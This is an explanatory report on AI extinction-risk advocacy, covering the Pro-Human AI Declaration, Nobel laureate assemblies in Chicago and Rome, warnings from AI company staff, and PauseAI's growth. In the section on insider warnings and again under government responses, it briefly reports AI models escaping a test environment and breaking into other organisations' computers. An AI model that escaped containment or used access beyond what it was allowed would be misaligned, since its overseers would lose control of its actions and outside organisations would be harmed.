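Campaigners sought endorsements from organisations as well as individuals for the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which broadly calls for humans to stay in charge of AI and for AI to serve people instead of replacing them. The home page of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) opens with the logos of about 40 endorsing organisations rather than the names of Nobel laureates. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats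 of America, PauseAI and ControlAI, but none of the leading AI companies. A union can explain a declaration to its members in a way that a Nobel laureate cannot, but many of these groups care more about jobs and children than about extinction.

By late 2026 both organisers had distanced themselves further from the AI companies. The Center for AI Safety is collecting signatures for a global slowdown under international agreements. According to Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, video creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them lead the campaign, and the center will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. In November the Future of Life Institute attacked a single company in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then build even better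 ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the center's statement in 2023.

### Hinton and the other laureates

The center named no Nobel laureate when it released its one-sentence statement. In October 2024, two people who had already signed it won Nobel Prizes. Hinton shared the physics prize with Hopfield for work on neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shared the chemistry prize for using AI to predict the shapes of proteins. Campaigners quickly began citing the prizes, and ControlAI's *Sign our open statement* now begins with the words "Nobel Prize winners".

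Hinton had been famous among computer scientists for decades, but the Nobel Prize made his importance clearer to everyone else. On the day it was announced, he said he hoped it would make him more credible. In his speech at the Nobel banquet that December, he warned that people might lose control of digital beings more intelligent than themselves. He has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent.

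Laureates often speak outside their own field, which was a good objection to Lifeboat's list. The objection is weaker against the Red Lines call, because Hinton won his prize for the technique he warns about, and Doudna, who helped invent a method of editing genes, can judge whether AI might help someone make a dangerous virus. Acemoglu and Stiglitz study how institutions respond to new technology.

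But knowing how neural networks learn is different from knowing what companies, governments and superintelligent systems will do. Hinton didn't calculate his estimate of 10 to 20 percent from a model that others can check. Expertise in neural networks also doesn't settle the question, because leading researchers disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, has signed none of these appeals and dismisses fears of extinction.

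A list of signatures also can't show how many people refused to sign. Surveys give a better picture of disagreement because they include sceptics. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent. Hinton is more worried than that, but the typical researcher's concern is still enough to make extinction risk a respectable subject.

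### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

When the center released its one-sentence statement, the linguist Emily Bender wrote that "we should be concerned by the real harms", and not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Bender and other critics thought that talk of extinction distracted from the biased decisions, false information and exploitation that AI companies were already responsible for. They argued that the distraction suits the companies because nobody can sue over a future catastrophe.

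Hendrycks replied that societies can deal with more than one risk at a time. The Future of Life Institute gave a similar answer about its pause letter, and pointed out that it had supported the European Union's AI law and other rules on present harms. Meyer asked the environmentalist Bill McKibben why he had signed the center's statement when it might distract from climate change. McKibben said the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier, and he hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

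Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, some of whom read about catastrophic risks from AI. These readers became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. In general, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence about the public, but the experiments didn't test whether ministers with little time or foundations with fixed budgets can also attend to both.

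### Warnings from inside the companies

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Nolan later put the total above 1,300. Two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment not long before, which gave the employees reason for alarm. Unlike the company heads in 2023, they made a specific request, although having such tools would still fall well short of a decision to slow down.

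On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on the social network X that he had resigned from Anthropic. His colleagues started to reply within hours, and others replied over the next two days. News reports soon grouped these people together, so the table lists them separately. Several of them work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

| Who | Position at the time | What they said |
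|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Had just left Anthropic; earlier worked at OpenAI | People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and neither company is acting responsibly |
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | Coxon is right; the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade is above 10 percent |
| Samuel Marks | Leads an oversight team at Anthropic | Developers believe AI could cause extinction or something as bad, and senior staff worry most |
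| Joe Benton | Safety researcher at Anthropic | Coxon's account is "broadly accurate" |
| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff at OpenAI | Has no estimate for literal extinction, but thinks humanity will need luck |
| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind in June | Many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone |
| Paul Christiano | Joining OpenAI's non-profit board | The risk of losing control is 4 percent over one year and 15 percent over three |
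| Geoffrey Hinton | Physics laureate | A 10 percent chance of extinction is a reasonable estimate |

*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Coxon, Hubinger and Marks at length. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) refers to "two former Anthropic safety researchers", a description that fits none of the three. Coxon had left Anthropic, but his job there was to train models. Hubinger and Marks work on safety, but both were still at Anthropic, which is largely why their replies were so startling. Marks wrote in a personal capacity. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

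Leading scientists endorsed Coxon's warning less directly than the headlines suggested. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) names Christiano, who was not the researcher in the title. He runs the Alignment Research Center and once led alignment work at OpenAI (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) explains his own reasons for alarm and never mentions Coxon. Hinton gave his estimate on the BBC programme *Newsnight*, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Christiano and Hinton made Coxon's warning more believable, but neither signed anything nor vouched for what Coxon wrote about the two companies.

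Their estimates also measure different things. Hubinger estimated the chance that every human dies, while Christiano estimated the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, after which, he wrote, "most people could die". He also said that his figures express a personal belief and don't come from a model that gives precise or stable results. Averaging such estimates would be meaningless, though both researchers put the danger far above what anyone would accept from an aircraft.

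Coxon's post reached over 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post making a similar complaint when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's argument explains the gap. Most Americans had turned against new data centres earlier in the year, so many readers already disliked the industry. People also tend to find a claim more plausible the more often they see it, whether or not it is true. The extra views therefore don't make Coxon more credible than Leike or Sharma. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #81* that the company heads' own calls for a slowdown then drew still more public attention to the subject. PauseAI gained many new sign-ups that month.

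Critics again suspected marketing, since a product powerful enough to end the world sounds valuable. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that Anthropic was weeks away from a planned sale of shares that could value it at two trillion dollars. Coxon has the best answer to this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him as saying that he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation, though his former colleagues still did. But Hubinger's post looks more like candour than advertising, because telling investors that your company has no plan for controlling its future products is unlikely to help sell shares.

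Other critics wanted something more useful than alarm. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had left the public anxious without telling anyone what to do. The security experts Hall interviewed for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* argued that the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic. Their advice is compatible with Coxon's warning, since a company that can't keep a model inside a test environment has a security problem whether or not the model could cause human extinction.

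### Whether endorsements change minds

Much of the research on scientists' endorsements concerns subjects other than AI, but it gives some idea of how a statement can affect the public. Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, told some of their 10,527 participants that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. People who had underestimated the agreement corrected their view. Their belief in climate change and their worry about it rose slightly, but the message did not directly increase their support for public action.

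This suggests that expert statements do more to make concern about a danger respectable than to create demand for a law. AI campaigners also have a weaker message. They can truthfully say that hundreds of experts are worried, but not that 97 percent agree on the size of the danger, and journalists who want an opposing view can quote LeCun.

Scientists often fear that taking a public position will damage their credibility. *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (Kotcher, Myers and colleagues, 2017) tested this by showing each of 1,235 Americans one of six social media posts by a fictional climate scientist. In some versions he only reported a finding, and in others he urged people to act. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Scientists seem able to make a general call for action without losing credibility, but they may lose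 some by endorsing a specific, disputed policy.

Taking sides in an election is riskier. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Zhang told some participants that the scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned this trusted the journal much less, and fewer of them asked for its articles on vaccines. The endorsement barely changed participants' opinions of either candidate.

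These results support the center's decision to leave policy out in 2023, and the Future of Life Institute's effort to recruit both Bannon and Rice. They also suggest that asking for a ban could make some people trust the signatories less. That may still be worthwhile, because scientists who keep everyone's trust by never asking for anything specific get little use from it.

### What governments did next

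British prime minister Rishi Sunak shared the center's one-sentence statement the day after its release and said the government was looking at it very carefully. A week later he announced a world summit on AI safety. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read the statement aloud in full in her annual speech to the European Parliament. At Sunak's summit that November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States set up institutes to test new models, and President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

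The sentence clearly influenced what von der Leyen said, but it is much harder to show that it influenced what any government did. Sunak had already met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in the week before its release, and all three had met Biden earlier that month. Twelve members of the European Parliament had called for a world summit in April, in reply to the pause letter. By then, millions of people had also used ChatGPT, which probably did more than any signature to convince politicians that AI mattered. The center can reasonably claim, at most, that the sentence let officials use the word "extinction" without sounding foolish and perhaps brought the summit forward.

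The demands for a halt have achieved less. Three years after the pause letter, companies were still training larger models. In 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, close to what the Future of Life Institute's signatories want, but this was one senator's proposal and not a law.

Politicians from both sides responded to Coxon. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had asked for a treaty on superintelligence. On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down. But politicians already had plenty of reasons to be frightened, and Coxon gave them an occasion to say so. Over the summer, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' computers, and only days before he wrote, OpenAI's own leaders had said that AI was entering a frightening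 phase.

Several world leaders called for restraint at the United Nations later that month. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, but said the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions. The signatories of the Red Lines call had given governments until the end of 2026 to agree on enforceable limits, and with less than a month left, governments have not done so.

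## Joint appeals by Nobel laureates

Campaigners usually try to recruit Nobel laureates, but some laureates have organised appeals themselves. In 1992 the physicist Henry Kendall coordinated a warning about the environment that just over half of all living laureates signed. The physicists Brian Schmidt and David Gross helped start an assembly on nuclear war in Chicago in 2025, and a second assembly, in Rome in 2026, also took up AI. Laureates seem to collect each other's signatures easily, but examples of governments acting because of these appeals are much harder to find.

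### Warnings about the environment

Kendall had shared the 1990 physics prize for experiments that revealed quarks, and chaired the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group. The union sent his World Scientists' Warning to Humanity to government leaders around the world. The union counted 1,575 signatories, including 99 of the 196 living laureates. The warning covered the ozone layer, fresh water, the oceans, forests, the climate and population growth, and warned of "vast human misery" rather than extinction.

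Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2017), in *World Scientists’ Warning to Humanity*, checked what had happened to each danger named in Kendall's 1992 warning over the following 25 years. Carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 62 percent. The number of dead zones, areas of sea with too little oxygen for most animals, had risen by 75 percent, and an index of wild vertebrate numbers had fallen by 29 percent. The one clear success was the ozone layer, since emissions of the gases that damage it had dropped by 68 percent. Kendall's signatories can't take credit for that drop, because governments had agreed to restrict those gases in 1987, five years before the warning, and emissions peaked in the late 1980s.

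Half the world's laureates endorsed the warning and sent it to every government, but these figures show that most of the trends they complained about continued for decades, past Kendall's death in 1999. This doesn't prove that the warning was useless, because nobody knows how much worse things would have been without it.

Ripple and colleagues, mostly ecologists, wrote their article as a second warning, and 15,364 scientists from 184 countries signed it. They believed that no other journal article had been co-signed by so many scientists. They also thought that politicians respond to pressure, and called for organised grassroots efforts. However, they gave those efforts thirteen goals, including nature reserves, less food waste, smaller families and a more equal economy, so a reader could agree with all of them and still not know what to ask a minister for.

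In April 2021 the first Nobel Prize Summit brought laureates together with other scientists and with people from business, politics and the arts. Its steering committee wrote a statement on climate change, inequality and technology, which 126 laureates signed. According to the Nobel Prize Summit's *‘Our Planet, Our Future’ Statement Signed by 126 Nobel Laureates* (2021), the organisers sent it to the UN secretary-general and the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies shortly before the G7 summit that June. The signatories wanted the world to halve its greenhouse gas emissions by 2030. Their seven proposals were much vaguer than this target, and included measuring well-being alongside economic output, teaching the scientific method at all ages and spending more on basic research.

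At their meeting, the G7 leaders promised to cut their own emissions by about half from 2010 levels by 2030. Most of the seven countries had announced their targets before the laureates' statement came out, so the laureates can take little credit for the promise. Global emissions were still rising halfway through the decade.

The campaign for a Fossil Fuel Treaty asks for a more definite commitment: to stop expanding coal, oil and gas production and then phase it out. The Fossil Fuel Treaty's *Individuals* lists 101 laureates among the treaty's more than one million endorsers. The Dalai Lama and the chemist Frances Arnold are on both this list and the 2021 summit's. The specific and costly demand therefore attracted nearly as many laureates as the general one, though the comparison is rough because different people compiled the lists.

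The treaty campaign has achieved more than the other environmental appeals. In 2022 Vanuatu became the first country to call for the treaty, and more than a dozen others have followed, many of them small island states, but none of the largest producers has. The laureates played a minor part in the campaign, which had paid organisers and partner groups who could keep visiting governments after the laureates had signed. ICAN worked in much the same way and has also found small states far easier to persuade than the powers whose behaviour it most wants to change.

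### From Mainau to Chicago

In July 2024 about 30 laureates signed a new Mainau Declaration against nuclear weapons at their annual gathering in Lindau, where Born and Hahn had launched the first in 1955. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* traces the Chicago assembly to this declaration and credits Schmidt and Gross with the idea. Physics Today's *Nobel laureates issue declaration for the prevention of nuclear war* (2025) also credits a third physicist, Daniel Holz of the University of Chicago, who is not a laureate.

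Schmidt won his prize for finding that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and Gross won his for work on the force that binds quarks together. Neither discovery qualifies anyone to design an arms control treaty, so the organisers sensibly invited about 60 nuclear experts to join about 20 laureates at the University of Chicago from 14 to 16 July 2025. The last day was the eightieth anniversary of the first nuclear test.

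Of the organising committee's ten members, only Gross, Schmidt and Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, had won Nobel Prizes themselves. Two more came from organisations that had won the Peace Prize, Pugwash and Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese association of atomic bomb survivors. The others included Holz and Alexandra Bell, who runs the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Scientists from the wartime bomb project founded the magazine in Chicago in 1945, and it is best known for its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself. The laureates supplied the idea and the prestige, and the Bulletin hosted the meeting with Pugwash, the Outrider Foundation and the university's Existential Risk Lab, which Holz directs.

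The participants met in private, as at Pugwash, to discuss nuclear winter, missile defence, crisis psychology and AI, and then signed a public declaration. Like the Mainau laureates in 1955, they conceded that fear of nuclear war had helped to keep some stability, but they called a system that depends on fear forever "a reckless gamble". They wrote that only eliminating nuclear weapons would end the danger, and asked for smaller steps that a nuclear-armed government might take now.

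Nobody quite agrees on how many steps there are. Pugwash counts nine recommendations, while the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War counts 14 on its website, because several paragraphs contain more than one request. The main ones were these:

- Every state should keep to the moratorium on nuclear explosions and help bring the treaty banning all such tests into force.
- The United States and Russia should negotiate a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range weapons, and keep to its limits in the meantime. China should start serious talks about its growing arsenal.
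- Nuclear-armed states should keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, allow leaders more time to decide, and require at least two people to take part in any decision to use them.
- China, Russia and the United States should give up massive spending on missile defence, which can push an opponent to build more missiles.

The laureates left the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons out of their appeal. This made officials in nuclear-armed countries less likely to dismiss the text, and probably made it easier for arms control specialists to sign. By September 2025, 129 laureates and 44 nuclear experts had signed. Karen Hallberg, the head of Pugwash and a member of the committee, called the steps "urgent and realistic" but repeated that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons would avoid a tragedy.

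The scientific journal *Nature* covered the assembly in a news feature and an editorial, and CBS News reported the declaration and Bell's warning that New START was about to expire. The Indian security analyst Manpreet Sethi wrote that the declaration could reverse the trend if even one or two leaders listened to it.

In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same, which was close to what the laureates wanted. Russia had its own reasons for the offer, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Donald Trump had announced Golden Dome, a large missile defence programme, two months before the laureates' assembly, and he continued with it afterwards. In October 2025 he ordered the testing of nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said this would not involve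 nuclear explosions. The laureates also supported a UN panel on the effects of nuclear war, which the General Assembly had already voted to create in December 2024.

Events almost immediately went against the laureates' two most urgent requests, on New START and missile defence. However, a year is a short time in arms control, and the test ban came more than five years after Pauling's petition.

### AI and nuclear weapons in Rome

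The second assembly met from 14 to 16 July 2026. According to the Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026), IPPNW and the Chicago assembly initiated it, and the Vatican hosted it at Castel Gandolfo, the Pope's summer residence. Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration* also credits the Domus Communis Foundation and a dozen other institutions. Cardinal Silvano Tomasi, a retired Vatican diplomat, runs the foundation.

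More than 200 people took part. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) lists 30 laureates and laureate organisations, 30 universities and research institutions, and 20 leading AI figures, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The individual laureates included Gross, Schmidt, Santos, the journalist Maria Ressa and the Congolese surgeon Denis Mukwege. James Muller, who had helped found IPPNW as a young cardiologist, attended and pointed out that Russia and the United States now had no arms control treaties.

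The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly adopted *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), usually called the Rome Declaration. Its signatories argue that AI makes nuclear war more likely by leaving people less time to think in a crisis, helping attackers break into vital computer systems, and spreading false information that makes governments harder to reassure. They want a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons, and insist that no automated system should make the final decision to launch.

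The United States and China had already accepted part of this. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A treaty would make that promise binding and could bring in the other nuclear powers. The harder problem is AI's role before that decision, when software may filter the radar data or recommend a response to a president who has only a few minutes to choose. The term "reckless" doesn't specify which of those uses governments should give up. Ruth Mitchell, who chairs IPPNW's board, was more pessimistic than the declaration. She said that AI integration was well under way and couldn't be reversed, so the weapons themselves had to be eliminated.

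The signatories also made demands about AI in general. They called for a "coordinated slowdown" of the most capable systems, with shared ways to verify it. They said that nobody should start fully automated recursive self-improvement unless people can monitor the process and stop it, and that developers should publish the principles that guide their models and be liable if the models break them. These demands are stronger than the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in 2023, but much weaker than the prohibition on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute wants. The appeal sets no date for the slowdown and no limit on what companies may build.

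The Rome appeal went further on nuclear weapons than the Chicago one. Its signatories asked for negotiations to eliminate every nuclear weapon within an agreed period, and endorsed the 2017 ban treaty by name. This is probably because of who organised it. IPPNW had founded the campaign for that treaty, and the Holy See was among the first states to join it. A text that satisfied them was bound to be less welcome to the US and Russian governments than the practical steps listed in the Chicago appeal.

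The list of demands also grew much longer. Besides two arms races, the six principles in *Humanity at the Threshold* cover medical research, the environment, media literacy, the education of young leaders and a "digital commons" of data on existential threats. Giving each partner a paragraph helps a coalition grow, but it leaves journalists and diplomats with little idea of which demand comes first. The version in circulation misspells the title of the papal letter that inspired the meeting, which suggests that the drafters were in a hurry.

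The number of signatories is less clear than for Chicago. Aleteia reports that the 200 participants "affirmed" the declaration, while *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that just over a dozen laureates signed it at Rome's city hall on the last day. Affirming a text at the end of a conference commits a person less than signing it, particularly someone who works at an AI company.

### Calling on the public

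Both assemblies wanted ordinary people to put pressure on governments. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) lists public awareness and momentum as one of the Rome meeting's two purposes. Diaz-Maurin describes a call for the public to mobilise before humans lose control entirely. According to ICN's *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*, Gross said at the signing that people could no longer ignore threats to their children and grandchildren.

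The Chicago and Rome appeals gave the public little to do. The Chicago signatories asked scientists, civil society and "communities of faith" to put pressure on leaders. The Rome text mentions education and the inclusion of young people but has no instructions for worried readers, though they can sign it through the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Sign the Rome Declaration on AI & Nuclear Weapons*. Pauling's signatories could at least show the sheet to a colleague and post it back, and supporters of the 1980s freeze campaign could work to win a referendum.

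The organisers also seem to have doubted that laureates alone could draw a crowd. In Chicago the Kronos Quartet and the singer Allison Russell performed Bob Dylan's "A Hard Rain's a-Gonna Fall", and in Rome the actor Sharon Stone spoke at city hall.

### What laureates can offer

A Nobel Prize gives laureates access to influential people. The 2021 signatories had a channel to the G7 leaders, though a letter gives less access than a meeting. Santos and José Ramos-Horta, the president of Timor-Leste, know how governments work because they have run them. In Rome, laureates met staff from rival AI companies, nuclear specialists and cardinals, a group that few other hosts could have assembled. Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that Schmidt thought this had "clarified the risk".

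Informal contacts between scientists may matter more than the declarations. *Nature* noted in 2025 that contacts like the talks between American and Soviet scientists, which once helped to calm nuclear tensions, have become less common. Hallberg complained that countries now prefer competition to cooperation even in science. Laureates could help to rebuild those links, as some did at the early Pugwash conferences. But that work is slow and private, whereas a declaration needs a public launch, and Chinese or Russian officials may be reluctant to attend a meeting that ends with public criticism of nuclear deterrence.

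Laureates also claim to speak for more than their own countries. The Chicago organisers described them as a "stand-in for the world's collective conscience". This is a large claim for people chosen by committees in Stockholm and Oslo, mostly for scientific discoveries. Few living laureates come from Russia or China, so the group is no more politically balanced than Russell's signatories were in 1955. The claim is more convincing for peace laureates, who were honoured for what they did about violence, and for survivors of the atomic bombs, who suffered from it.

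The Vatican strengthened the claim in Rome. In May, Pope Leo XIV had published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching) about AI, and Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) describes the assembly as an explicit result of it. The Church has its own diplomats and members in almost every country, which a group of physicists cannot match. Catholic news services followed the meeting closely. But the declaration relies heavily on the Pope's phrases, so a secular or Chinese reader may take it for a Church document.

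### Why the appeals fade

Governments have hardly responded to the Rome Declaration. Bartonitschek reports in *Rom* that Rome's mayor, Roberto Gualtieri, welcomed it as a sign of the city's ambition to host debates on great ethical questions. No nuclear-armed government is known to have taken up the proposed treaty. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security policy group, called the text a useful starting point and said its value would depend on whether governments turned its principles into rules. Clarke reports that the organisers saw an urgent need for follow-up.

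Most laureates have research, teaching or other causes to return to, and many are old. Gross is 85, and at least six of the 126 laureates who signed the 2021 statement have since died, among them the writer Alice Munro and the biologist John Gurdon. The assemblies therefore depend on a few organisations with staff, chiefly Pugwash, the Bulletin and IPPNW, which also have their own programmes to run and fund. Organisations that have won the prize can outlast individual laureates. The International Peace Bureau won in 1910 and still sends a co-president to these meetings, though it is less clear what an award to people long dead adds to the argument.

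The appeals also compete with one another for attention. Two months after the Chicago assembly, ten laureates signed the call for red lines on AI. Two weeks after the Rome assembly, employees of the AI companies published their own letter, and Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew far more attention than either assembly. The same names also recur. Gross, Schmidt and Santos had signed the 2021 climate statement, and so had Owen Gaffney, who later observed the Chicago committee for Nobel Prize Outreach. Each list looks impressive on its own, but a minister who has seen several may doubt that a new one adds anything.

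On 2 December 2026 another group of laureates met the Pope. They were in Rome for the twentieth World Summit of Nobel Peace Laureates, a separate series of meetings, to discuss nuclear weapons, the climate and AI. Before the summit opened, Joseph Gerson of the International Peace Bureau cited experts who see up to a 20 percent risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to the Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates*. In *Partecipanti al Summit dei Premi Nobel per la Pace*, Leo XIV (2026) encouraged the visitors to work for the responsible development of AI and to keep seeking a disarmed peace. He didn't mention the declaration that other laureates had adopted at his summer residence less than five months earlier, or the treaty and the slowdown they had asked for.

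## PauseAI and its national volunteer groups

PauseAI is an international campaign group that wants governments to halt development of the most capable AI systems. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started it in 2023, and a handful of people came to its first protest that May. By mid-2026 it had national groups in more than 15 countries and had spent less than $600,000 in three years. Tens of thousands of people signed up within days in September 2026, and about 1,000 marched through London that November. Unlike the laureates' assemblies, PauseAI gives worried members of the public plenty to do, though it is much less clear that politicians respond.

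### From a chat server to a federation

Meindertsma began with a Discord chat server, where the first members met for weekly calls. PauseAI lists protests that May at Google DeepMind and at Microsoft in Brussels, where protesters demanded a summit on pausing AI. Rishi Sunak's summit that November wasn't about a pause, and PauseAI organised a protest at Bletchley Park for its opening day. According to Joseph Miller, now the director of PauseAI UK, only he and one other person took part in the British group's first protest (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*).

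Volunteers elsewhere began handing out flyers or contacting politicians in their own countries. Most had never campaigned before, and some groups folded when one or two people moved away or got too busy. This account comes from *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a fundraising appeal that two of the group's leaders, da Rui and Fournes, published in mid-2026. They had good reason to present PauseAI favourably, but they also mention failures, such as a team retreat that produced no clear results.

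In the early years about twenty people shaped PauseAI's direction, though attendance varied from meeting to meeting. In December 2025 Maxime Fournes, a former machine learning engineer who had led the French chapter, became chief executive, and a small paid team took over. Meindertsma now chairs the board. According to Longterm Wiki, the board's secretary is Otto Barten, who also runs the Existential Risk Observatory.

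### Why PauseAI asks for a treaty

PauseAI wants governments to sign a treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful AI systems. It doesn't ask any country to pause alone, because other countries would catch up and companies could train their systems abroad. Da Rui and Fournes think many company heads and ministers stay in the race only because they expect everyone else to. These leaders might accept a limit that applied to everyone, and a treaty would also restrain those who are happy to take the risk.

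In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller (2026) explains how the treaty would work. An international AI Safety Agency would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems. Governments could enforce its decisions because very few companies make the specialised chips that AI needs. Any large enough group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman system, which would help poorer countries demand a share of the benefits. Once researchers knew how to align such systems, the agency would control each one before its release and could use it to enforce the agreement.

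That last step would make the agency extremely powerful, and the veto is a weak protection against its misuse. PauseAI also leaves the detailed drafting to other organisations, such as MIRI, so its volunteers are campaigning for a treaty whose most important clauses others will write.

Da Rui and Fournes also give a practical reason for demanding a pause, arguing that a movement can't rally behind a list of carefully qualified policies and "needs one clear, defensible demand". They see the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and say they would support a better one if it appeared. In their view, a pause requires public demand, agreement among experts, support from several major governments, a ready-to-use technical plan, and a movement that can act quickly after a shocking event. PauseAI mostly leaves building expert agreement and preparing the technical plan to others.

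### How a local group starts

The German chapter has a routine for starting local groups. It first finds a leader, who may be an existing volunteer or come from a local effective altruism or AI safety circle. A volunteer who works full-time on local groups then plans a first event with people in the city, travels there, and helps them hand out flyers and advertise online. After the event, the new group joins a monthly call with the others, and the national chapter starts to track its results. The chapter offers topics and activities for later meetings. Groups often try their own ideas, and the chapter can repeat successful ones elsewhere. The chapter also keeps a group going if its leader has to leave.

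The visit is probably the most valuable part, because the first volunteer in a city may not know anyone else who shares the worry. But recruiting leaders from effective altruism circles will tend to bring in more of the same young, highly educated people.

PauseAI expects chapter leaders to teach people to do the work and then help the best of them to lead, so that growth doesn't depend on how many staff the central team can hire. It also runs a training conference called PauseCon. About 60 volunteers attended the first one, in London in June 2025. Miller writes that the German organisers left with renewed purpose and then collected professors' signatures, and that another volunteer, Didier Coeurnelle, initiated and funded the next conference. About 80 people from 15 countries attended it, in Brussels in February 2026. Within weeks some of them had founded a Belgian chapter, and others were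 exploring whether they could sue governments for neglecting the risk.

Shared experience also saves volunteers time. One founder of the Australian chapter spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician and then handled the first meeting badly. New volunteers there get sample emails, and an experienced colleague can go to the meeting with them.

By mid-2026 about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, more than PauseAI could take on. PauseAI pays some volunteers €175 a month, and in December 2025 it set out to raise €21,000, enough to pay ten of them for a year. Far fewer people work regularly for the group than apply. Before the September surge, Miller estimated that PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who spent more than three hours a month working behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably come to an event.

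### What the central team controls

Like IPPNW and ICAN, PauseAI is a federation. Its charter commits every chapter to the same values, mission, public positions and messaging guidance. Chapters can add to these but can't contradict them, and they decide almost everything else for themselves.

A chapter needs a brand licence to use PauseAI's name, and the central team can revoke it. By mid-2026 the team was also taking over the web domains and social media accounts that chapters depend on, so that it could withdraw those. Local groups pass press enquiries to their national chapter, which sends the important ones to the communications director. Every member signs a code of conduct. Da Rui and Fournes treat nonviolence as a fixed principle and promise to publicly disown anyone who advocates violence.

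These powers would let the centre expel a chapter that started campaigning for something else. But the centre would mostly use them after the damage was done, and the expelled volunteers could carry on under a new name. The powers are least useful against violence, because a single attacker could ruin the group's reputation before the centre acted. Da Rui and Fournes accept this, and write that the harm would be catastrophic unless they acted fast.

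### France, Australia and the gap in Asia

PauseAI's most developed chapter is in France. It has more than a hundred paying members, employs its own staff, and started ten local groups in the first half of 2026. PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* reports about 30 articles in the French press about the chapter's protests, and many podcast episodes with Fournes that passed 100,000 views. The chapter asked municipal election candidates to make pledges on AI safety, and turned its campaign on the G7 summit into a kit that other chapters can reuse.

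Da Rui and Fournes call the French chapter self-sustaining, but if each of its hundred members gave €20 a month, it would raise only €24,000 a year, roughly one modest salary. Fournes, who founded the chapter, worked for PauseAI full-time and unpaid for two years, mostly on building the French group. Few countries will have a well-spoken AI engineer who can afford to do that.

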